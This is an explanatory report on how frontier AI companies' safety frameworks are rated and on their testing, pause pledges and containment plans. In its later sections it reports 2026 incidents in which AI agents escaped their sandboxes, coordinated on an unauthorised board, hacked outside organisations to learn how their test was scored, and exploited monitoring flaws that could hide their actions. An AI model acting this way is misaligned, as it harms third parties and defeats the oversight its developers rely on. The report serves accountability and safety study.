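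Changes over time are harder to interpret because SaferAI changed what it rates. For its first ratings, in October 2024, it looked at everything a company had published, including research papers and system cards. By July 2025, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported, it was reviewing only safety frameworks, on 65 criteria. That edition gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both dropped since 2024, and OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind. The new rules alone could have produced the drops, so they don't show that the two companies had become less careful. Anthropic, for instance, described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 paper, which could count in its favour under the old rules but counts under the new ones only if its framework mentions it. SaferAI had sensible reasons for the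 change, since a research paper may describe an experiment that the company has since abandoned, and large companies publish more of everything. However, the change means that the 2024 ratings no longer work as a baseline.

The scores are also becoming outdated, because they describe the frameworks as they stood in October 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy and before Meta and Google DeepMind issued new editions in 2026. Anthropic's rewrite removed the commitment to pause unilaterally that had earned the company one of the top scores for halting development. Stelling and colleagues welcome the long explanations Anthropic published of the change, because such explanations let outsiders judge whether a company has learned something or just relaxed its rules.

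A second assessment, from the University of California, Berkeley, reached a similar conclusion. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Berkeley researchers compared Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta with high-priority practices for general-purpose AI. They found "varying levels of alignment" and called for stronger documentation and controls, including in risk assessment and in managing models after release. The design resembles an earlier Berkeley project, a profile of risk management standards for general-purpose AI that the university tested retrospectively. If the new assessment used that profile, the companies also fell short of guidance written for AI.

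SaferAI's results fit this description. The same four companies score between 20% and 34%, their risk analysis is weak, and nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on looking for new kinds of risk after release. But eWeek gives no scores, so the results agree only in general terms, and Berkeley might well rank the four companies differently. The two groups also may not be entirely independent. Ziosi and colleagues, who catalogued the unsolved problems of frontier AI risk management, include people from both SaferAI and Berkeley, and the two institutions may share a view of good practice.

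### Is it fair to judge AI companies by nuclear or aviation standards?

Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and don't claim that any AI company could reach 100% today. They point out that other industries took decades to develop these practices. They defend the high bar by arguing that regulators, investors and the public may expect safety frameworks to give the same kind of assurance that risk management gives in other industries.

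*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI (2026)*, a proposal for American policy, would have the United States treat AI as it already treats nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens and weapons systems. Within six months, government agencies and national laboratories would publish a scale of hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. The scale would be modeled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels used in laboratories. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, an arrangement based on federal oversight at nuclear plants and large financial institutions.

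SaferAI gives nearly every company 0% for seeking outside guidance on its risk tolerance. An airline would never have to write that part of the document, because a regulator has already decided how much risk is acceptable. Some of the low scores therefore reflect the absence of a regulator as much as the failings of a company.

One objection to the comparison is that the older industries deal with hazards that stay much the same. A reactor of a familiar design can fail in ways engineers have studied for years, while a new AI model may have abilities nobody expected. The Department of Energy can also classify nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold. AI models have no comparable quantity to measure, so any scale of hazard levels would depend on capability evaluations, which are much easier to dispute.

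Another objection is that loose wording is useful if a framework's main purpose is to help a company learn, since a rule written too early may be wrong and people may skew their assessments to avoid triggering it. Stelling and colleagues accept that this is a legitimate use and think current frameworks serve it better than they serve outside accountability. But lawmakers have begun to rely on the frameworks for accountability. California can fine a company for violating its own framework, but a framework that says only what the company "may" do is hard to violate.

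These objections are stronger against some parts of the checklist than others. Nothing about AI prevents a company from employing internal auditors, giving each risk an owner, or separating the person who challenges a decision from the person who makes it. It is fair to hold AI companies to the standard of other industries on these points, and they fall well short of it. It is harder to blame them for not using risk analysis methods that may not exist, but the missing analysis still matters. In aviation, a new design doesn't carry passengers until the manufacturer can show that it is safe enough, even if the calculation is difficult.

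## What is known about what companies do in practice?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta publish enough for outsiders to see roughly how they test a model before release. xAI publishes less, and DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral publish almost nothing on the subject. Very little is public about how any company handles models that only its own staff use. Most of this evidence comes from the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year. The index grades what companies report having done as well as what they promise in their frameworks, whereas SaferAI scored only the promises.

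### The index and its grades

The fourth edition appeared in July 2026. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and grouped it under 37 indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its models. They also sent the companies 35 questions about matters that are rarely public. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, but xAI, for the first time since the index began, did not.

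Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Each expert graded only the domains close to their own field and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get each company's overall score.

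| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 (A+ = 4.3) | Risk Assessment | Safety Frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F | D- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D- | D |
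| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The Risk Assessment grade comes closest to measuring practice because it covers the tests and reviews companies have carried out on their current flagship models, not what they have promised to do. Two reviewers thought OpenAI tested for the widest range of risks. Another praised Anthropic's tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims.

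Letter grades can mislead when scores are close. A C+ is worth 2.3 points on the American scale that the institute uses. OpenAI missed that by 0.02 points, and the institute's text lists its grade as C+ in one place, so its drop since December may mean very little. Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek also dropped, and only Meta rose.

Over a longer period the grades have improved. According to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*, the first edition, from November 2024, gave Anthropic a C, Google DeepMind a D+ and Meta an F. By December 2025, all three were at or within one step of their present grades. Most of the improvement was in documents. Between the first and fourth editions, Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from D+ to B- and Google DeepMind's from D- to C. For risk assessment, Anthropic got a C+ both times and Google DeepMind rose from C to C+. This comparison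 is rough because the first edition used 42 indicators and the reviewers may expect more from a company that is testing a stronger model. The last two editions are easier to compare because they share 35 indicators and most of the panel.

Grades for Existential Safety, the domain that covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, have hardly changed. Anthropic got a D+ in 2024. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), published in December, no company scored above a D for the second edition in a row. In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top grade of D+. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Fortune (2025) that companies openly pursuing superintelligence have no plan for managing it safely.

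The reviewers also complained in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had a lasting replacement.

### Which dangers the companies test for

The institute's grading sheets set out the evidence the reviewers saw, and are more informative than the grades. This table shows the areas in which each company published dangerous-capability tests or related safety tests for its flagship model. "Misalignment" means a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend.

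| Company and model | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattack | Automated AI research | Misalignment | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Meta, Muse Spark | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
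| DeepSeek, V4 | no | no | no | no | no |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | no | no | no | no | no |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | no | no | no | no | no |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | no | no | no | no | no |

Companies with a "yes" can have done very different amounts of work. For cyberattacks, xAI tested Grok 4.1 on two existing sets of questions and tasks. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on standard hacking challenges, 15 simulated networks and an open-ended search for flaws in widely used software, and three outside organisations ran their own tests. For biology and chemistry, Anthropic had nine biologists and two chemists probe its model, while OpenAI compared its model's answers with those of PhD scientists.

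Z.ai published one relevant result, GLM-5's score of 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. Z.ai reported the score as an achievement and drew no conclusion about risk. It could have served as a key risk indicator if the company had said in advance what score it would consider worrying.

Even the companies that test thoroughly reach conclusions that are hard to compare. On biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Claude Opus 4.7 had passed its threshold for known weapons, and decided the model needed the stronger safeguards. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High but below Critical. Meta judged Muse Spark to be high risk without safeguards and moderate or lower with them. Google DeepMind put Gemini 3.1 Pro below even its alert threshold, a warning level set below the capability threshold, because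 the model still couldn't give sufficiently complete instructions for critical stages. xAI assigned no risk level. The models and thresholds differ, so an outsider can't tell how much of the variation in these conclusions reflects real differences in danger.

It also matters whether the company tested the model it later released. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta report that they did. Google DeepMind changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety tests, although it described the changes. It refers readers to a report on the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro, for details of its methods. This may be adequate if the two models are similar, but readers have to trust that they are.

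### How hard the testers push

The five companies that publish tests all describe some elicitation. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta give their models software tools during the tests and allow extra reasoning time or repeated attempts. Meta also condenses the record of earlier steps so the model can continue working on long tasks.

A model's score on hacking tests depends heavily on how many attempts it gets at each task, and companies count attempts differently. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96% of its Cybench tasks, counting each attempt separately. On its own hacking challenges, OpenAI counted a task as solved if any of twelve attempts succeeded. Meta reported Cybench results for anything from one attempt to thirty. A model with a one-in-five chance on each independent attempt would score 20% by Anthropic's method and about 93% by OpenAI's. OpenAI's method better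 reflects an attacker who can retry easily, while Anthropic's better reflects one who would be caught after a single failure. Comparing the published percentages without checking the number of attempts is therefore misleading.

Giving a model more time to reason doesn't always bring out more of its ability. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly worse on cyberattack tests in Deep Think mode, which gives it extra reasoning time, than without it. The result without Deep Think reached the alert threshold, so the company would have underestimated the model if it had tested only in Deep Think mode.

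Companies can also test a "helpful-only" version of a model, which hasn't learned to refuse dangerous requests. Refusals can hide so much of a model's ability that they change which safeguards a company thinks it needs, as in the invented case of Heron. Anthropic, Meta and xAI report using helpful-only versions in at least some of their tests, and OpenAI gave outside researchers versions of GPT-5.5 that refused less often.

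The sheets list nothing similar for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A year earlier, in its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), the Future of Life Institute had specifically asked Google DeepMind to publish results for models without guardrails. The company may well run these tests without publishing the results, since the reviewers credit the leading companies as a group with using helpful-only versions of their models.

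### Trials with people

None of the nine companies reported a human uplift trial for its flagship model in the index. In such a trial, researchers give people a task, let some of them use the model, and compare the two groups' results. This is the most direct way to find out whether a model makes people better at a dangerous task. One reviewer called the omission "a big threat vector".

Companies have run uplift trials on earlier models. Anthropic ran two with Claude Opus 4.6, one of which was a virology exercise for experts with doctorates. Anthropic still lists uplift trials in its description of its general process, but for Opus 4.7 it relied on expert red-teaming and automated tests. OpenAI has not mentioned a randomised uplift trial since the GPT-5 system card. Panoplia Laboratories, partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, ran a randomised trial of physical laboratory work in which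 some novices could use language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others could use only the internet.

This is a serious gap, because companies define many of their weapons thresholds in terms of uplift. They are deciding whether a model has passed a threshold without measuring what the threshold describes. If an earlier model gave novices a lot of help in a trial, its successor probably would too, but if the earlier model gave them little, the successor may still be dangerous. Companies may not have time for a careful trial with human subjects, because they now replace their flagship models within months.

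### Outside testing and internal use

OpenAI discloses the most about outside testing before release. For GPT-5.5, it named the biosecurity group SecureBio, the security company Irregular, Apollo Research (which looks for deceptive behaviour), and the American and British governments' AI testing bodies. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, the evidence includes a simulated attack on a corporate network by the British body and a partnership with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. One reviewer still thought Anthropic had a "minimal external footprint". Google DeepMind reports outside tests of Gemini in all five risk areas, but the sheets mostly omit the testers' names.

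Hardly any company asks an independent expert to check its own tests. A government institute may find that a model can't break into a simulated network, for example, without checking the quality of the company's biology tests. The reviewers also had doubts about the outside testers' independence, partly because OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay them.

Outside testing before release can also come too late, because a company can use a new model for its own coding and research before releasing it. In the survey, only OpenAI explained how its outside tests related to this internal use, and it admitted that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The reviewers reasonably criticised this, and the institute recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before that use begins. The other companies may do the same or worse, but they avoided this criticism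 because they did not explain their practice.

Some companies publish findings about internal risks. OpenAI looked for misaligned behaviour by having GPT-5.5 redo samples of the work that coding agents had done inside the company. It reported no evidence that the model had the tendencies or the long-range autonomy it would need to copy itself out of the company or sabotage research. Anthropic reports that it monitors internal use, and it rates the overall alignment risk from Opus 4.7 as "very low", though higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview.

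The institute nevertheless left internal use out of its main indicator on dangerous-capability tests because companies disclose too little about it. California's emergency office may now know more about internal use than the reviewers did, because large developers send it summaries.

### Why one framework gets both a B- and 34%

The index reviewers gave Anthropic a B- for its safety framework, while SaferAI gave it 34%, even though the institute took its indicators for this domain from SaferAI, which also shared its evidence. The results differ because different people applied the indicators in a different way to different versions of the framework.

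SaferAI used fixed weights, so a missing item such as internal audit lowered the total however good the rest of the document was. The index reviewers gave a single letter grade covering four broad headings, so a reviewer who thought detailed threat models mattered more than auditors could grade on that basis.

The standards differ too. SaferAI measured the framework against an ideal taken from older industries. The institute also asked for absolute grades rather than grades on a curve. But its reviewers were grading nine companies, four of which had no framework, and they may have found it hard not to give some credit for being the best of the group. Converting the letter grade to a percentage doesn't make the two ratings comparable. A B- is 2.7 points out of 4.3, or 63%, but that scale wasn't designed to measure how much of good practice a company has covered.

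SaferAI also scored the framework before Anthropic rewrote it, while the index reviewers saw the new version. The reviewers liked its detail and its provisions for outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, but disliked its retreat from a unilateral pause, which one of them said had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The B- averages their individual grades, which the institute keeps confidential, so outsiders can't see how far the reviewers disagreed.

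The reviewers could also give credit for things outside a company's published framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework, so there would have been nothing to score under SaferAI's method. The reviewers still gave both a D-, partly because the companies have dedicated safety teams.

The two assessments agree more about the order of the companies than about how good each one is. Anthropic comes first and OpenAI second in both, and xAI comes last among the five companies that have frameworks and were assessed by both groups. Only Google DeepMind and Meta swap places. We can therefore be fairly confident that Anthropic's framework is among the best available, but much less confident that it is good.

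### Plans for a model that escapes control

A narrower review in August 2026 by Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that promotes safe practices in frontier AI development, put Anthropic near the bottom. It examined what Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI had published about containing a model that tries to evade human control. Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026), an Italian news report, says Guidelight judged the companies on six priority practices from its own standard, including monitoring what models do inside the company, halting a system when the number of flagged incidents rises, and publishing the results of independent checks.

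Guidelight looked above all for a containment plan, which, according to Inc. Russia, it defines as a protocol that a company prepares in advance and activates when it detects a model trying to get around its controls. The plan should settle which permissions the company will revoke, who may keep working with the model and on what conditions, and when to shut it down completely. Companies should write this down early because staff may have little time to argue in an emergency, and some may rely on the model for their work.

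OpenAI got the highest mark, three out of five, although it had published no formal plan for future incidents. Guidelight credited it for repeatedly suspending work, including internal use and training, after safety incidents, and for describing what had to happen before the work resumed. Steven Adler, Guidelight's chief scientist and a former safety researcher at OpenAI, links the mark to the Hugging Face breach in July, after which OpenAI disclosed more about how it isolates a misbehaving model. A company that had never needed to contain a model would have had less to disclose and might have got a lower mark.

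Anthropic and Meta got the lowest marks. Guidelight noted that Anthropic's August risk report doesn't list restricting a model's deployment as a possible response to a misalignment incident. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that if the company detected a model trying to evade control, it would assess the risk and decide whether containment was appropriate. It's sensible not to shut a model down for every odd action, but this approach leaves the company to decide during an emergency what a containment plan is supposed to settle beforehand.

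The other companies disclosed little more. OpenAI said it had a process for restricting permissions, suspending work and taking a model fully offline, and that it had used this process. Google said the review didn't reflect the full range of its safety measures, but didn't answer when asked whether it had an unpublished containment plan. Meta also declined to say whether it had one, and pointed to its existing system for assessing risk.

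Companies may have an innocent reason for this reticence. Lily Li, a lawyer who specialises in privacy and AI, told reporters that a company could be sued for false advertising if it made very specific public commitments and failed to keep them. A company with a good plan might therefore keep it private on legal advice. New laws could change how companies weigh this risk. California already requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would require them to build and maintain technical means of shutting down a model in an emergency.

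### When secrecy and weak practice look alike

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is difficult to tell whether a company does little or just discloses little. It can't grade some practices at all. For example, its index has no indicator for spending on protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose it. The institute also can't verify what companies do report, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful. Its grades could therefore be too harsh on a secretive company and too generous to one that describes its work well.

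If a company has published no uplift trial, the chance that it ran one anyway depends on how often it publishes its trials. As an invented example, if half of all companies run trials and publish four out of five of them, a company that has published nothing has about a 17% chance of having run one. If they publish only three in ten, the chance is 41%. Anthropic publishes long system cards, so when it reports no trial for Opus 4.7, it probably didn't run one. The lack of a published trial from Mistral or DeepSeek is much weaker evidence that none was run. The F grades at the bottom of the index are fair as marks for public accountability, but they are the least informative grades about what happens inside the company.

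Chinese companies give their regulators information that they don't publish. National rules require security assessments before release, and a company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 5% of its turnover or lose its licence. Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek may therefore have test results that no outside reviewer has seen. However, the institute found no binding national rule or standard in China that explicitly addresses the risks of frontier AI, so those results may not cover weapons or loss of control.

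Companies' own accounts of their practices help only a little. The reports they file with the OECD under the Hiroshima Process are useful for comparison because every company answers under the same headings. The institute describes the OECD's 2025 synthesis of these reports as one of the first comparative views of how companies manage risk. But each company writes its own report, so the reports have the same weakness as the index's survey. The index records only whether a company has filed a report. Public statements are even less useful. According to The American Bazaar, when reporters asked about an earlier edition of the index, xAI sent an apparently automated reply, "Legacy media lies." OpenAI said that it shares its frameworks, evaluations and research, and Google DeepMind said that it would keep innovating on safety as its models improve.

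Employees can reveal what a company wants to keep private, and the institute says investigative journalists have uncovered some undisclosed practices. Only Anthropic and OpenAI publish their whistleblowing policies. Meta's policy is reasonable as written, but the reviewers marked the company down because it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts a person's criticism of the company. The institute found no reports of whistleblowing or retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Some reviewers counted this slightly in the companies' favour, and others thought there was too little evidence to judge.

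## What happened when commitments and controls were tested?

By the summer of 2026, several companies had loosened their promises to pause. The public then learned that models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Both companies suspended some of their work, and OpenAI held back a model it had planned to release.

### How Anthropic's pause pledge changed

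Until February 2026, Anthropic called its Responsible Scaling Policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures "that will keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic would have to stop development and release if the safeguards for the next level of ability weren't ready in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, no longer contains this promise. GovAI notes that it is now unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet its remaining commitments.

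Anthropic's old pledge was less binding than many readers thought. The first edition, from 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second edition widened the exception to cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case Anthropic would also press the US government to act. This exception was in a footnote, and GovAI thinks Anthropic should have corrected readers who took the pledge to be binding.

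Under the old policy, Anthropic began with demanding safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't match them. Under version 3.0, it begins with less demanding safeguards and will strengthen them if other companies strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. For example, Anthropic used to commit to security strong enough to stop a government from stealing the weights of more capable models. It now recommends that level of security to the whole industry instead of committing to it. Anthropic hasn't lowered any safeguard already in place. It promises to keep its current protections against the use of its models for biological and chemical weapons, whatever its competitors do. It also promises to try to match a competitor's safeguard that works better than its own, if the cost is similar.

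The new version also drops nuclear and radiological weapons, along with cyberattacks, which Anthropic had listed as an ability it was still assessing. The policy gives no reason, but GovAI suggests Anthropic may no longer expect these risks to lead to a catastrophe. Five months later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. The break-ins were far smaller than the catastrophes the policy is meant to prevent, but they were cyberattacks, which the policy no longer covered.

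Anthropic worries that the least careful developers would set the pace, and it attributes this to a collective action problem. Everyone would be safer if all developers held back, but a developer that holds back alone achieves little and loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. The second reason, according to GovAI, is that declaring that a model had reached a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it.

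GovAI disliked the change at first but became more positive after studying it. It saw three choices for Anthropic. The company could keep the pledge and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the pledge and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the pledge, explain why, and publish more about its plans and risks. GovAI prefers the third choice, partly because it had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

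GovAI still sees real losses in Anthropic dropping its pledge to pause. Breaking that pledge would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, while a company that calls the risk unacceptable in a report and releases the model anyway will probably attract less attention. A pause would also have been a credible signal that a leading developer considered the danger serious. Other companies may now weaken their own pledges without publishing anything in return. GovAI adds that if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation than it has. The company could also have made less demanding promises on its own, such as requiring board approval before it releases models above a set capability level.

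Much of the case for dropping the pledge depends on how far behind a pause would leave a company. Later in 2026, OpenAI stopped important training twice, for two weeks and then for 11 days. In November it still released a model that, by OpenAI's account, beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work. This is some evidence that a leading company can stop for weeks without falling behind. But OpenAI was repairing faults that its engineers knew how to repair. Anthropic's old policy could have required a much longer stop, because it depended on security that may take years to build. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, says the highest grade of security isn't currently possible.

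### Pledges at the other companies

The expert panel behind the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 AI Safety Index accused the four leading companies of "moving the goalposts" on their pledges to pause. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several panelists share its concerns. However, the companies' own documents partly support the accusation.

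OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, barred the company from further developing a model whose risk was still Critical after safeguards. The April 2025 version instead calls for safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk, which leaves more to judgement. It also lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announces the change and remains more protective than the competitor.

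In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said it would pause development or release, or take other precautions, if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. In the February 2025 version, it added that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Under Meta's "uniquely enable" test, a competitor's release can also loosen Meta's limit.

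xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. At launch, outsiders therefore had no test results from the company to compare with the thresholds in its draft framework, which it dropped a month later.

By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both asking for rules that would bind all developers. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a proposal from OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman to require every developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass an agreed level of capability. Companies that took more precautions would then no longer be at a disadvantage. A few hours earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed legislation on the pace of development. GovAI had asked for something like this in March, but OpenAI's text doesn't specify who would enforce the limits or what governments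 would do.

### How models reached outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents (models that carry out a series of actions on their own) could develop cyberattacks. The agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments that should have kept them isolated from other systems. They got out and broke into systems at Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents were probably responsible.

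METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the main purpose was to learn how the test's scoring worked, and that stealing the answers mattered less. Isolation failed for hundreds of agents together, which a risk estimate that assumed each agent would fail independently would have missed.

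The sandboxes failed first, and monitoring didn't make up for it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI admits that it had concentrated its monitoring on models in internal use and on frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and hadn't monitored every run in which models used tools. Based on later testing, OpenAI also believes that the safeguards then on its public products would have prevented the incident. If so, it already had adequate protection but wasn't using it where these agents were working.

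OpenAI's framework did little to close that gap, because it required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, and OpenAI hadn't yet given any model that rating. So the company could have followed this part of its framework exactly and still had the accident.

OpenAI has since run its new monitoring system on a recording of the incident. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI's new procedure gives responders another 30 minutes to establish that such an alert is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, so on these figures they would have stopped the agents after about an hour. But the test was easier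 than a live incident, because the engineers already knew what had happened and agents in a recording can't change their behaviour to avoid a new monitor.

On 20 September, a configuration error gave an OpenAI research model limited internet access during training, and an agent reached a public chatbot service, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Isolation had failed again, two months after OpenAI began strengthening it. This time, by OpenAI's account, its monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI had reported the incident publicly by 25 September, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

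Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July, although the tests went back to April. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The failed control was the test design, which Anthropic had misconfigured.

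Anthropic had rated Opus 4.7's alignment risk "very low". The breach doesn't prove that rating wrong, because a model given a hacking exercise may attack a real target without pursuing any aim of its own. But it does mean that a low rating for a model's intentions is weak evidence of how much harm the model can do in a badly designed test.

OpenAI has reviewed its models' activity since July and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that the disclosures after the Hugging Face breach included the hacking of an Australian government website. California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and blames a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety.

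These figures can't show whether OpenAI is more careless than its competitors. The 80 incidents are alleged in a lawsuit, and the 100 organisations were found partly because OpenAI searched for them. A company that kept poorer records, or never looked, would have fewer incidents to report.

METR and Redwood Research, which also evaluates AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal system in a pilot earlier in the year and found other weaknesses before anyone was known to have exploited them. They published the results on 22 October. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they hadn't verified this. Such flaws also make OpenAI's detection times less informative, because a monitor can quickly flag only the actions it records.

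### What the companies stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted work in the second half of 2026. The table lists the main interruptions.

| Company | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier models running code or internet tools in research clusters, after the July incident | Until each piece of work met new controls |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
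| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, after the September incident | 11 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October | Cancelled |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
| Anthropic | Initial training of new frontier models | Six weeks |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. This training is risky at this level because the model may need tools and a realistic environment to practise in. OpenAI first stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a restricted way of running code, then reviewed each piece of work separately, giving priority to safety and alignment research.

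OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported the same day on the pause and on OpenAI's shift of resources towards safety. Ten days later, OpenAI restarted its largest run under new security requirements but continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

These measures require money as well as time. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it watches. At that rate, a company that spends $10 million running models in research would spend roughly another $2 million monitoring them. OpenAI also reports that rebuilding its research systems caused great expense and delay, but it gives no total.

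The September stop was broader than the one in August. It lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. During the stop, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. One flaw was in Brotli, a compression tool that many other companies use, so the exercise had some benefit outside OpenAI. Training resumed on 1 October without access to the live internet, but OpenAI didn't announce this until 23 October.

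OpenAI also built a system that can halt research models' output within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't have to build their own. This makes a pause much easier to carry out, though someone still has to notice the problem and give the order.

Anthropic described its response to the breaches in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). It halted outside cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, paused the training environments it considered riskier. It later delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks, but told reporters it had decided this independently of any security incident. The delay therefore can't be counted as a response to the breaches, though it is evidence that Anthropic will accept a slower schedule.

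### Why OpenAI released a model at Critical

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It applied its strictest security requirements and began monitoring all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI compared this with June 2025, when it strengthened safeguards as its models approached the High threshold for biology. Acting before it is certain that a model has crossed a threshold is sensible, since a company that waits for certainty may already have been running a dangerous model for weeks.

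OpenAI became confident in the rating over the next three and a half weeks. A model can qualify as Critical by finding serious unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and developing ways to exploit them without human help. It can also qualify by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of developing attacks from known flaws. Because some of the test material might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, Astra discovered and exploited unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system.

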